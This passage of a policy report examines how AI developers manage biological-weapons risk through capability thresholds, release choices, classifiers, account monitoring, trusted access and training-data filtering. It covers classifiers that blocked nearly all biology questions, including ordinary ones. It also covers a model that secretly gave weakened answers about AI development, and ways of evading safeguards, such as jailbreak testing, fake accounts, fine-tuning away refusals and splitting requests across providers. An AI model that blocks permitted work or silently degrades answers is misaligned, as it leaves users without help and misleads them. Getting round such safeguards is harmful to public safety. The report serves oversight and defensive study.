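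An independent body would address the verification problem. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is a partial precedent, though it concerns a different danger. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material, and METR concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. Outsiders with access can therefore reach unwelcome conclusions, but METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation. After an outbreak, investigators would need legal power to demand records from every provider involved.

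They would also need to see all the evidence together. The anthrax reviewers had about 9,000 pages of scientific material from the FBI, but they had no mandate to assess the criminal case. Near the end of their work, they learned about samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme, but they received only limited information about the samples. A body investigating AI assistance would have to combine laboratory results, police evidence, intelligence and chat logs, and no single agency or company is likely to hold all of these.

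Such a body could also test whether the model mattered, which no company is likely to do in its own defence. It could give the suspect's questions to the same version of the model and ask specialists whether the answers were correct. It could then compare how people of similar training perform on harmless versions of the task, with and without the model. These tests are possible only if somebody has preserved the model as well as the conversations. Developers routinely retire old models, and Anthropic withdrew one of the two that the bird flu researcher used before the work was finished. Keeping a secure copy of each retired model, along with the safeguards in force at the time, would cost little compared with training it.

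## When do developers hold back a model because of biological risk?

Developers usually respond to biological risk by blocking some of a model's abilities and releasing the rest. No major developer appears to have cancelled a release because of biological risk alone. Developers block abilities when testing gives them reason to think the model could give dangerous help, or when they can no longer rule that out by testing. In June 2026 Anthropic also reserved a model's full biological abilities for vetted users.

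### How a threshold works

A developer that sets a capability threshold names an ability in advance, tests new models for it, and promises a response if a model has it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls such promises "if-then" commitments and uses biology as an example. If a model could help someone create dangerous weapons, Anthropic should add stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Deciding early helps because the company commits itself before it has a finished product and customers waiting for it.

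The tests seldom give a clear answer, so a lot depends on what the developer does when in doubt. Let *q* be the probability that a model has the dangerous ability, *H* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. Adding them is worthwhile if

*q* × *H* > *C*.

In a made-up case, there is a 20 percent chance that a model can help someone cause an outbreak, and if it can, safeguards would prevent 500 expected deaths a year. The safeguards then prevent 100 expected deaths a year, even though the model probably doesn't have the ability. A developer that waited for proof before adding them would be treating the 20 percent chance as zero.

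### The thresholds in use

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5, defines two biological thresholds, which also cover chemical weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) has one for this kind of misuse, called CBRN uplift 1.

| Threshold | Who the model would help | What they could do with it |
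|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Make or obtain known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and use them |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Develop novel weapons, because the model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" |
| OpenAI, High | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "create known biological or chemical threats" |
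| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can do all the work itself | "develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or have the model produce a threat "without human intervention" |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale |

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and OpenAI's High threshold are nearly the same, since both concern someone with basic training and a type of weapon that already exists. CB-2 and Critical both concern novel weapons, but CB-2 depends on whether a model can replace a rare expert, while Critical depends on whether it can enable an expert to do something new. A model that greatly improved an expert team's chances could therefore reach Critical without reaching CB-2.

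To decide whether a model reaches the High level, OpenAI compares the help it gives with what tools available in 2021 could provide. This baseline excludes modern chatbots, so a model can meet the threshold even if competitors' models offer similar help. OpenAI defines the "severe harm" it is concerned with as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

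The companies also promise different responses. If a model reaches High, OpenAI requires strong security during development and safeguards against misuse before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. For models that it treats as CB-1, Anthropic blocks dangerous requests, vets users who want exemptions, pays outsiders to find weaknesses and protects the weights against theft. Google DeepMind sets alert levels below its threshold to give itself time to prepare.

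Other developers publish frameworks too. OpenAI says Meta's framework helped inform OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track. In the 2025 version of its framework, Meta promised not to release a model that would significantly help someone carry out a specified catastrophe, and to stop developing one that would uniquely enable it.

### Precautions in 2025, restrictions in 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with its stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, the first time it had applied them to a model. It did this as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with biological weapons, according to its *System card* (2025). *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025) describes the measures as tighter security around the model's weights and restrictions on a very narrow set of weapons topics.

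In July 2025 OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

Both companies acted before anyone had published a large laboratory trial of such models. The Active Site trial, which ran that summer, was too small to show whether the precautions were necessary.

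By 2026, developers also worried that models could help experts. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce novel weapons. Four months later, Anthropic found that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 but judged that it did not reach CB-2.

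Anthropic released the model in two versions with the same weights. Fable 5 is open to the public, but its classifiers detect biology and chemistry topics and, in Anthropic's own apps, pass those requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 went first to a small group of partners who defend important software, and Anthropic said it was setting up a separate programme for vetted users with beneficial biological projects. Anthropic also restricted the model because of its skill at hacking.

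Later findings were similar. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2 in July. It reached the same judgement about Mythos 5.1 in September, though this time "with some uncertainty", and gave the public version the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes it as the company's first model at that level. Its biology results in the desk tests were mixed. OpenAI's response to Astra is still the best available guide to what the company might do if a future model approached Critical in biology.

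### How Mythos 5 could help experts without reaching CB-2

A model can make an expert team much more effective and still be unable to replace its experts. Suppose that a well-funded team with a leading specialist has a 10 percent chance of developing a novel weapon, and that a model doubles this to 20 percent. A team with the model but no specialist might still have almost no chance, and CB-2 concerns this second team.

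The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 could replace a specialist came from a harmless exercise on plant disease. Anthropic paired each of six biologists, three of whom specialised in plant disease, with an expert in using language models and gave every pair 16 hours with Mythos 5. Two of the three pairs without a specialist produced better plans than all three pairs with one. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

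Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. It may have, but no team worked without the model, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have won without it. There were also only six teams. If all six had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five.

Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Several expert testers said Mythos 5 did work they would otherwise have asked a specialist consultant to do. Two biologists rated the model as comparable to or better than a knowledgeable specialist.

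However, Anthropic found that the model extended published knowledge well but rarely produced new ideas. It tended to accept whatever plan the user proposed, and sometimes carried out a plan even after detecting a flaw in it. In a separate trial, five teams of three people used the model to plan catastrophic biological scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also argued that models usually do worse in real work than in tests, especially when their users lack the skill to steer them.

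Those are reasonable grounds for saying that Mythos 5 could not replace most leading specialists, but they are less reassuring about a state programme, which would have its own specialists to supply ideas and catch mistakes. Anthropic acknowledged much of this. It thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, and it rated the risk from novel weapons as low but higher than for any of its previous models.

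Anthropic (2026) had also revised the definition of CB-2 two weeks earlier, on 26 May, to "better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version focused on help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, not a substantive change. That is hard to accept, given that Anthropic believed Mythos 5 could speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially raise their chances of developing a novel weapon. Under the earlier wording, that finding would have made it much harder to say that the model fell short of CB-2.

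No evidence has emerged that Anthropic changed the definition so that it could release Mythos 5. It restricted the model's biological abilities anyway, but that decision depended on the company's judgement rather than on the threshold. A less cautious developer could have used the same finding to justify releasing the model without those restrictions.

### Ways to release a model

| Option | Who can use the risky abilities | Example |
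|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everyone | Claude Sonnet 4, with only Anthropic's lighter protections |
| Release with safeguards | Anyone who gets past the safeguards | Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent |
| Separate version for vetted users | Those users, plus anyone who gets past the safeguards on the public version | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| Delay | The developer's staff, for the time being | GPT-6 Astra, because of cybersecurity |
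| No release | The developer's staff | None known on biological grounds |

Full release makes sense for a model that adds little to what people can already do. Releasing a model with safeguards keeps most of the benefits, but the protection depends on how well the safeguards block harmful requests. Developers who host their models can at least tighten the safeguards later.

A developer can block far more in its public model if it offers a separate version to vetted scientists who need the blocked abilities, but the vetting is the weak point. Dario Amodei suggested at an Anthropic science event in June that AI companies could build on pharmaceutical companies' existing rules for dangerous materials, The Irish Times reports. That would help exclude people who have no good reason for access, but the suspected anthrax attacker of 2001 worked at the kind of institution that would have passed the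 vetting.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objects to long restrictions on access. He wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI sees little sense in keeping powerful models for "a chosen few", according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026). Restricted access does give a few companies and institutions an advantage over everyone else. Altman's objection is weaker when the restriction covers one dangerous subject and the public can use the rest of the model.

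Delay is useful if the developer spends the time on safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra. In early August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company was following the approach it had taken to biology in 2025. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release.

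Competition limits how much risk a delay can prevent. If a developer waits six months but a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards after two, the delay prevents at most two months of added risk. Under Righetti's estimate of 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, that is about 2,000 expected deaths. His estimate assumes that AI helps far more people succeed than any trial has shown, so delaying a current model would probably prevent far fewer.

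Cancelling a release would stop novices from using a model, but someone could still steal the weights. Anthropic thinks that a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards.

### Should developers set their own thresholds?

The main reasons to let developers do this are practical. They can test a model months before anyone else sees it and change the tests quickly when old ones stop being useful. Their policies have also led to precautions. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 without proof that it was dangerous, and OpenAI slowed its work on Astra. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

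Public commitments also give critics a written standard against which to check a developer's conduct. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several small breaches of its own policy, including finishing some tests three days late and running others without some basic methods for getting a model to perform at its best.

However, a company that writes its own rules can also change them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July, which makes five versions in less than five months. OpenAI has said it is rewriting its framework as its models approach or cross the thresholds. Some of these changes may be improvements, since early thresholds were partly guesses about technology that did not yet exist. But a threshold is much less useful if the developer can revise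 it just as a model gets close.

The most important example is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the version that applied in 2025, Anthropic could deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it considered this appropriate, which any company can do without a policy.

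In its February report, Anthropic argues that continued development passes a cost-benefit test because it keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things. This reasoning has some merit. If a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the world may end up with equally dangerous models and worse safeguards. But the argument could justify almost any release, since staying competitive always helps a company remain in a position to do beneficial things.

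OpenAI likewise said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab*, 2025). Such exceptions depend on marginal risk, the risk that one company's model adds to the risk from everyone else's. If five companies offer equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little, even though together they are responsible for all of the added risk. Anthropic deals with this better by also estimating how high the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

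Outsiders cannot easily check decisions made inside the companies. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but company leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject its advice. *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in August 2026 and divided the work on biological and other extreme risks among other units. The new arrangement could work as well as the old one, but it leaves no single team for outsiders to hold responsible.

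Outside testers can correct some of this. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind often work with specialist evaluators such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio. But Steph Guerra of RAND pointed out that nobody can test the whole process, because that would mean letting someone build a biological weapon.

Outside reviewers can still check whether a developer's conclusion follows from its evidence. MCNAIR agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably does not reach CB-2, but criticised how the company had decided. The judgement rested on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. MCNAIR estimated that the human competitors on one automated test had two to ten times the resources Anthropic gave the model, so the result may understate the model's ability. Anthropic had let outsiders examine a near-final version for other dangers, including the risk of a model acting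 on its own, but had disclosed no such review for biology.

Since April 2026, the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers the company chooses. These reviews may come too late to affect a particular release, because Anthropic does not publish a risk report with every model. MCNAIR wants an outside assessor to see all the unpublished evidence for each major release and publish a conclusion. The assessor would not need the power to block a release, because a public statement that the evidence did not support the company's rating would make it harder for the company to release the model.

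## How can access to a hosted model be controlled?

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can check who is asking, what they ask for, the model's output and the account's other activity. These checks work best against anonymous novices who ask openly for something dangerous, and worst against a scientist at a real institution who presents a harmful project as ordinary research.

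Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the public and restricted versions of one model, show how the checks fit together.

### What happens to a request

Anyone who wants to ask Fable 5 a question about virology first needs an account. Opening one usually takes little more than contact and payment details, although Anthropic doesn't accept customers in some countries. Determined people can get past these checks. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, people who copy the abilities of the company's models often use thousands of fake accounts to do it.

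The question then goes to a classifier, which decides whether Fable 5 may answer it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company builds this classifier by writing rules that separate permitted from restricted biology, preparing training examples based on the rules, and training a small AI system on those examples. The classifier checks everything the model would read, including attached files and web search results, so a harmless message can be blocked because of an attached document.

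Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said it was blocking much more because it had become more concerned about well-resourced groups and because its models had become better at practical science. In one test, models of this class predicted the properties of unpublished variants of a virus used in gene therapy better than specialised protein models did, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

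Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. In August it retuned the classifier to let through most everyday health and education questions, but much of virology, toxicology and molecular design is still blocked. The classifier has to block questions largely by subject because a question seldom shows why someone is asking it. Scientists who make a live vaccine must grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. A question from either project could look exactly like one from somebody planning harm.

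If the classifier flags a biology question, a weaker model answers it, at first Claude Opus 4.8 and later Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice of the switch and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. Software developers who connect their own programs to Fable 5 get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

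Switching models is a mild response, which makes sense when most flags are false alarms. Suppose that 1 biology request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier flags 95 percent of dangerous requests and 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would flag about 1,000 harmless ones and, on average, about one dangerous one. If every flag led to a ban or a police report, nearly everyone affected would be innocent.

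Falling back to a weaker model prevents harm only if that model can't do the dangerous work or refuses to do it. Opus 5 is weak only compared with Fable 5, and it far outscores specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Newer Opus models are even stronger. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6 percent on a protein-design test, while Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1 percent. If a model like Opus 5.5 becomes the fallback, most of the protection will have to come from its own safeguards.

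One of those safeguards is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. During training, developers reward it for declining such requests or giving a safe partial answer. This works reasonably well when somebody asks openly for a weapon. But the model can't verify a user's reason for asking, so it can't distinguish a convincing false reason from a true one.

A separate program called a classifier can check the model's answers and cut off a dangerous one partway through, even if a user has persuaded the model to help. People have evaded both trained refusals and classifiers, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent this completely. The company aims to make evasion slow and expensive enough that it can detect an attempt before anyone uses the method widely. For example, it charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks, so anyone who probes the safeguards with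 thousands of requests has to pay for them.

Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 could give deliberately weakened answers to requests about AI development without telling the user, but that it redirected biology requests openly. Anthropic expected the hidden measure to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. After an outcry in June 2026, the company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible, according to Willison (2026), a software developer's blog post that quotes its statement to WIRED. Secretly weakening answers about biology would make it harder for attackers to find the limits of the safeguards, but a doctor or vaccine researcher could also act on a bad answer without knowing that it had been weakened.

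### Watching an account over time

A series of questions can reveal more than a single question usually does. Suppose that a classifier has only a 20 percent chance of flagging each question in a dangerous project, and that an employee reviews any account with three flags. If the flags are independent, someone who asks 20 such questions has a 79 percent chance of triggering a review. A classifier that misses most individual questions can therefore still identify most of the people who ask many of them. An honest virologist would also get flagged repeatedly, so an employee has to review the account before the provider does anything drastic.

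Providers can look for such patterns only if they keep records. For models as capable as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic introduced a rule to keep all requests and answers, including those of business customers, for 30 days. It says it uses the records only for safety, logs every time an employee looks at them, and deletes nearly all of them after that. Thirty days is short compared with a laboratory project, since the Active Site trial alone lasted eight weeks. A reviewer with one month of records could easily miss how a slow project began, unless the provider had flagged the early requests and kept them for longer.

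Some customers will not accept even 30 days of data retention. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept copies of the foundation's private questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. In September Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers will store the records on cloud systems they control, automated systems will monitor those records, and by default the customer's own staff will do any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no retention.

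The compromise protects trade secrets, but it relies on institutions to investigate their own people, which is a serious weakness if the danger comes from inside. An employer may be slow to suspect a respected colleague, and a laboratory that is part of a secret weapons programme has no reason to report anything.

When a review finds something that ordinary research doesn't explain, the provider can restrict or suspend the account. Suspension takes effect at once but may not last, as in Anthropic's chikungunya case. A provider can also withdraw a hosted model from everyone. Anthropic temporarily suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch. It restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations once the US government approved.

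Referral to the authorities is the only one of these steps that can stop a person who has already moved on to other tools. Police can search a home and question people, which a software company cannot do. Referral can also do the most damage to an innocent scientist, so it should follow human review, never an automated flag alone.

### Trusted access for biologists

A classifier that blocks most questions about virology also blocks many scientists who have good reasons to ask them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all respond by vetting some users and giving them abilities that are unavailable in the public version.

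*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out OpenAI's conditions for access. The programme admits organisations rather than private individuals. Applicants must have a verifiable identity, a verifiable link to the organisation and the authority to act for it. The research must also fit the organisation's mission. Approved purposes include vaccine development, public health work and supervised teaching.

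OpenAI also tries to guard against dishonest employees at the organisations that apply. The form asks applicants to confirm that they have ways for staff to report misconduct, controls such as regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for monitoring how staff use the programme. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, and OpenAI can demand more documents or suspend access at its own discretion. The terms do not require an outside audit, so OpenAI depends heavily on what organisations declare about themselves.

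OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block help with weapons and OpenAI continues to monitor use.

OpenAI offers its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, only through a separate programme. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), the programme accepts organisations that work to improve human health, do legitimate research and have strong security. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced a related scheme for government partners and vetted developers who build tools against biological threats. If the vetting works, people trying to detect and treat an outbreak will have better tools than anyone trying to start one.

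In June 2026, Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers a model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed. By September, it was instead offering Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research. The later design is safer because a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password would still face some restrictions.

Anthropic said in August that it had enrolled the first participants and was setting up the programme with the US government. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of American organisations. By late November, life scientists could apply for its successor, Mythos 5.2, through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic has not explained in its announcements what part the government plays in choosing users or checking on them afterwards.

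The Irish Times reports that Google DeepMind also vets users for access to advanced abilities and monitors accounts, but the article doesn't give the company's criteria. Dawn Bloxwich's team at the company reviews and investigates suspicious activity across its models.

### Who is likely to get through?

Vetting can establish who applicants are and where they work, but not what they will do with the answers. The other controls have different gaps:

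| Control | Most likely to stop | Least likely to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Banned users who return with the same details | Anyone with a false or borrowed identity |
| Trained refusal | Novices who ask openly for help with a weapon | People with a believable scientific reason |
| Classifiers and fallback | Novices and trained individuals who need the strongest model | People who can manage with the weaker model |
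| Review of accounts | People who ask one provider many suspicious questions | People who need only a few answers |
| Suspension and referral | People whom the provider or police can identify | State programmes under their own government's protection |
| Vetting for trusted access | Anyone without a suitable institution | Insiders at approved institutions |

Several imperfect controls can be strong together, but only if they fail for different reasons. If three controls each stop 80 percent of dangerous users and their failures are unrelated, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, get past all three. If all three miss the same people, 20 percent get through. Real controls probably fall in between, because a professional's cover story that works on the model may well work on a human reviewer too.

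State programmes are the hardest case because a government can provide genuine laboratories, qualified staff and accurate paperwork. In explaining its safeguards, Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which concludes that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Blocking entire subjects for the general public and giving only a few institutions trusted access makes more sense against such an opponent than judging each person's honesty. The threat from states also explains why Anthropic blocks so much biology unrelated to weapons.

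### How well do the safeguards work?

The published figures are better evidence of how often safeguards interrupt people than of how many dangerous requests they stop. Anthropic's best-known figure is an 85 percent fall, in its own tests, in biology-related fallbacks, which interrupt users, after the August retuning. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and dual-use research, but its announcement includes no detection rate.

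Vals AI, an independent company that compares models, tested Fable 5 before its classifier was retuned and found that it refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored about 93 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the ones it refused, and about 56 percent when Vals AI counted refusals as wrong. So on more than a third of the questions, Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8, the weaker model, answered correctly.

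These results are good evidence that the original classifier rarely missed an ordinary biology question, but weak evidence about attackers, because the testers didn't try to disguise their questions. They also show why a fallback alone may not withhold much knowledge, though answering exam questions is far easier than guiding a real project.

Anthropic has published tests in which people tried to evade the safeguards, but presents them as evidence about cybersecurity. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats safeguards across many different requests, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. It is unclear how far either result applies to biology, where the line between permitted and forbidden help is harder to draw.

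A more useful test would have outside biologists try to complete whole restricted projects on the public version, using the fallback model as well as Fable 5. Unlike a count of blocked questions, this would show how much of each project they could finish and how soon Anthropic noticed them.

### Requests spread over several providers

Reviewing accounts is much less effective if people divide their questions among providers. In the earlier example, someone who asked one provider 20 questions had a 79 percent chance of receiving the three flags that trigger a review. If the same person asks four providers five questions each, and the providers use identical classifiers, the chance that at least one of them records three flags falls to about 21 percent. If the providers pooled their flags, the chance would return to 79 percent.

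The platform in the chikungunya case did something similar when it sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. A restriction at one company may even make the problem worse by pushing the most suspicious requests to the provider with the weakest safeguards.

Companies can share some information at little risk to their users. A description of a new method of evasion, or of a suspicious pattern of questions, need not identify anybody, and other providers can use it to retrain their classifiers. Recognising one person across several companies requires names, payment details or other identifiers, so a mistake could follow an innocent scientist everywhere unless each company treats a competitor's warning as a reason to look at the account rather than to ban it.

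Even full cooperation between providers would cover only those that take part and keep records. Providers would also have little to share about someone who asks a hosted model only the innocuous questions and asks a downloaded model the rest.

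## What can be done about models whose weights anyone can download?

Most of what can be done has to be done before a developer publishes the weights. The most promising option is to leave dangerous biology out of the training data so that the model never learns it, but the main experiments on this used models far smaller than today's leading ones. The other options would mostly delay misuse.

### Why controls on hosted models stop working

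The classifiers that protect a hosted model run on the provider's computers, so they don't come with a download. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines have no account to suspend, and no provider sees their requests.

Trained refusals do come with the weights, but users can remove them with a little further training, because refusal training mostly changes whether a model answers and leaves its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing safeguards consistently failed within several hundred steps of further training, each step being one small update to the weights. Thinking Machines, a company that has published two open-weight models, accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open release.

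A developer who discovers a problem can publish a safer version, but anyone who has the old one can keep using it.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated longer gaps for two Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable as a closed model from the previous December. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two further estimates.

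| Estimate | Lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, hacking skills only | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

The choice of tests explains some of the spread. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

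None of these figures is specific to biology, where the gap may be smaller. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's open-weight model, Beam, with 12 others. All 13 beat the human experts on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens.

| | Virology questions | Pathogen questions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 56.4% | 60.7% |
| Beam | 52.0% | 61.0% |
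| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.0% | 48.3% or more |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 60.0% |
| Human experts | 21.1% | Median below 31% |

The virology questions are the text-only part of a newer version of the Virology Capabilities Test. On the older version, which includes images, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 both scored between 55 and 60 percent. This rough comparison gives no sign that open models are far behind on this skill.

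Open-weight models are much further behind on refusals. SecureBio wrote 398 biology requests that a model should refuse when they come from the general public, and tested 52 open and closed models on them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the most cautious model refused almost all of the requests, while every open-weight model refused fewer than half. Some newer open models do better. In Reflection AI's tests, Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77 percent and Beam 65 percent, but the DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models each refused 36 percent or less. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

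No comparable biology results appear to be public for Xiaomi's MiMo models or the French company Mistral's models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades and ranked Mistral last, but it grades companies on safety in general, so its grades are weak evidence of how much biological knowledge their models have.

### What a four-month lead is worth

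Suppose that better models add 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic, which is the increase experts gave in the 2025 survey for models as good as top virologists. Suppose also that a control on hosted models removes all of that added risk, but becomes useless after four months because an equally capable open-weight model appears. The control then averts

1.2 × 4/12 = 0.4 percentage points.

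At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the survey's minimum, that comes to 400 expected deaths. With a lag of eight months, the control would lower the risk by 0.8 percentage points, which would avert 800 expected deaths.

The calculation assumes that the control works perfectly while it lasts, that nobody steals the hosted model's weights, and that the open model gives attackers exactly the same help. It also assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the year and changes as soon as the available models do. This last assumption is doubtful. If an attack takes a year to prepare, someone who has to wait four months for a model may attack four months later. The control would then save lives only if some would-be attackers gave up or were caught in the meantime.

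The gain also comes only once for each advance in ability. Over five years, the better models would add 6 points of risk, and the control would avert 0.4 of them, or about 7 percent. Controls on hosted models are still worth having because developers can repeat the gain with each new advance. But open models already answer virology questions about as well as the best closed models do. If that skill alone were enough to add the 1.2 points, controls on hosted models would now come too late to remove them, so the example is best read as a guess about the next dangerous ability.

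### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A user can't recover knowledge that a model never learned. To test this idea, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Before training some of them, they used a list of dual-use biology terms to remove about 8 percent of the documents in the main training text. They also built a more selective filter, with a small classifier that reviews the flagged documents and restores the harmless ones. This filter used less than 1 percent as much computing as the training.

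The filtered models knew much less about the subjects that the researchers used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and did no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier methods could withstand.

That is a large improvement, but the earlier standard was very low. 300 million tokens is about 0.05 percent of the 550 billion that each model originally learned from, and a well-funded group could afford the computing. Collecting the text might be harder, since 300 million tokens would fill roughly 2,000 books.

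The filtered models could still use the missing information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool, and none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood every attack. Filtering therefore protects best against novices, who often can't find the right documents or recognise them. It would do less to hinder a trained biologist who already has the papers.

It is also unclear whether filtering works as well in the largest models. Beam has more than 70 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment. Thinking Machines warns that a model that reasons well might work out what the filter removed, but also notes that much of biology consists of specific experimental findings, which are hard to deduce from general principles.

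Later research has mostly been encouraging. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical text as a harmless stand-in and went beyond filtering by training a small model to be bad at the subject while it learned everything else. Restoring the knowledge then took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) examines removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. It also suggests that a developer could give the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one, because the developer can add the missing material back fairly easily while an attacker would still find it hard. An open-weight developer could do this by publishing the filtered weights and hosting the complete model for vetted scientists.

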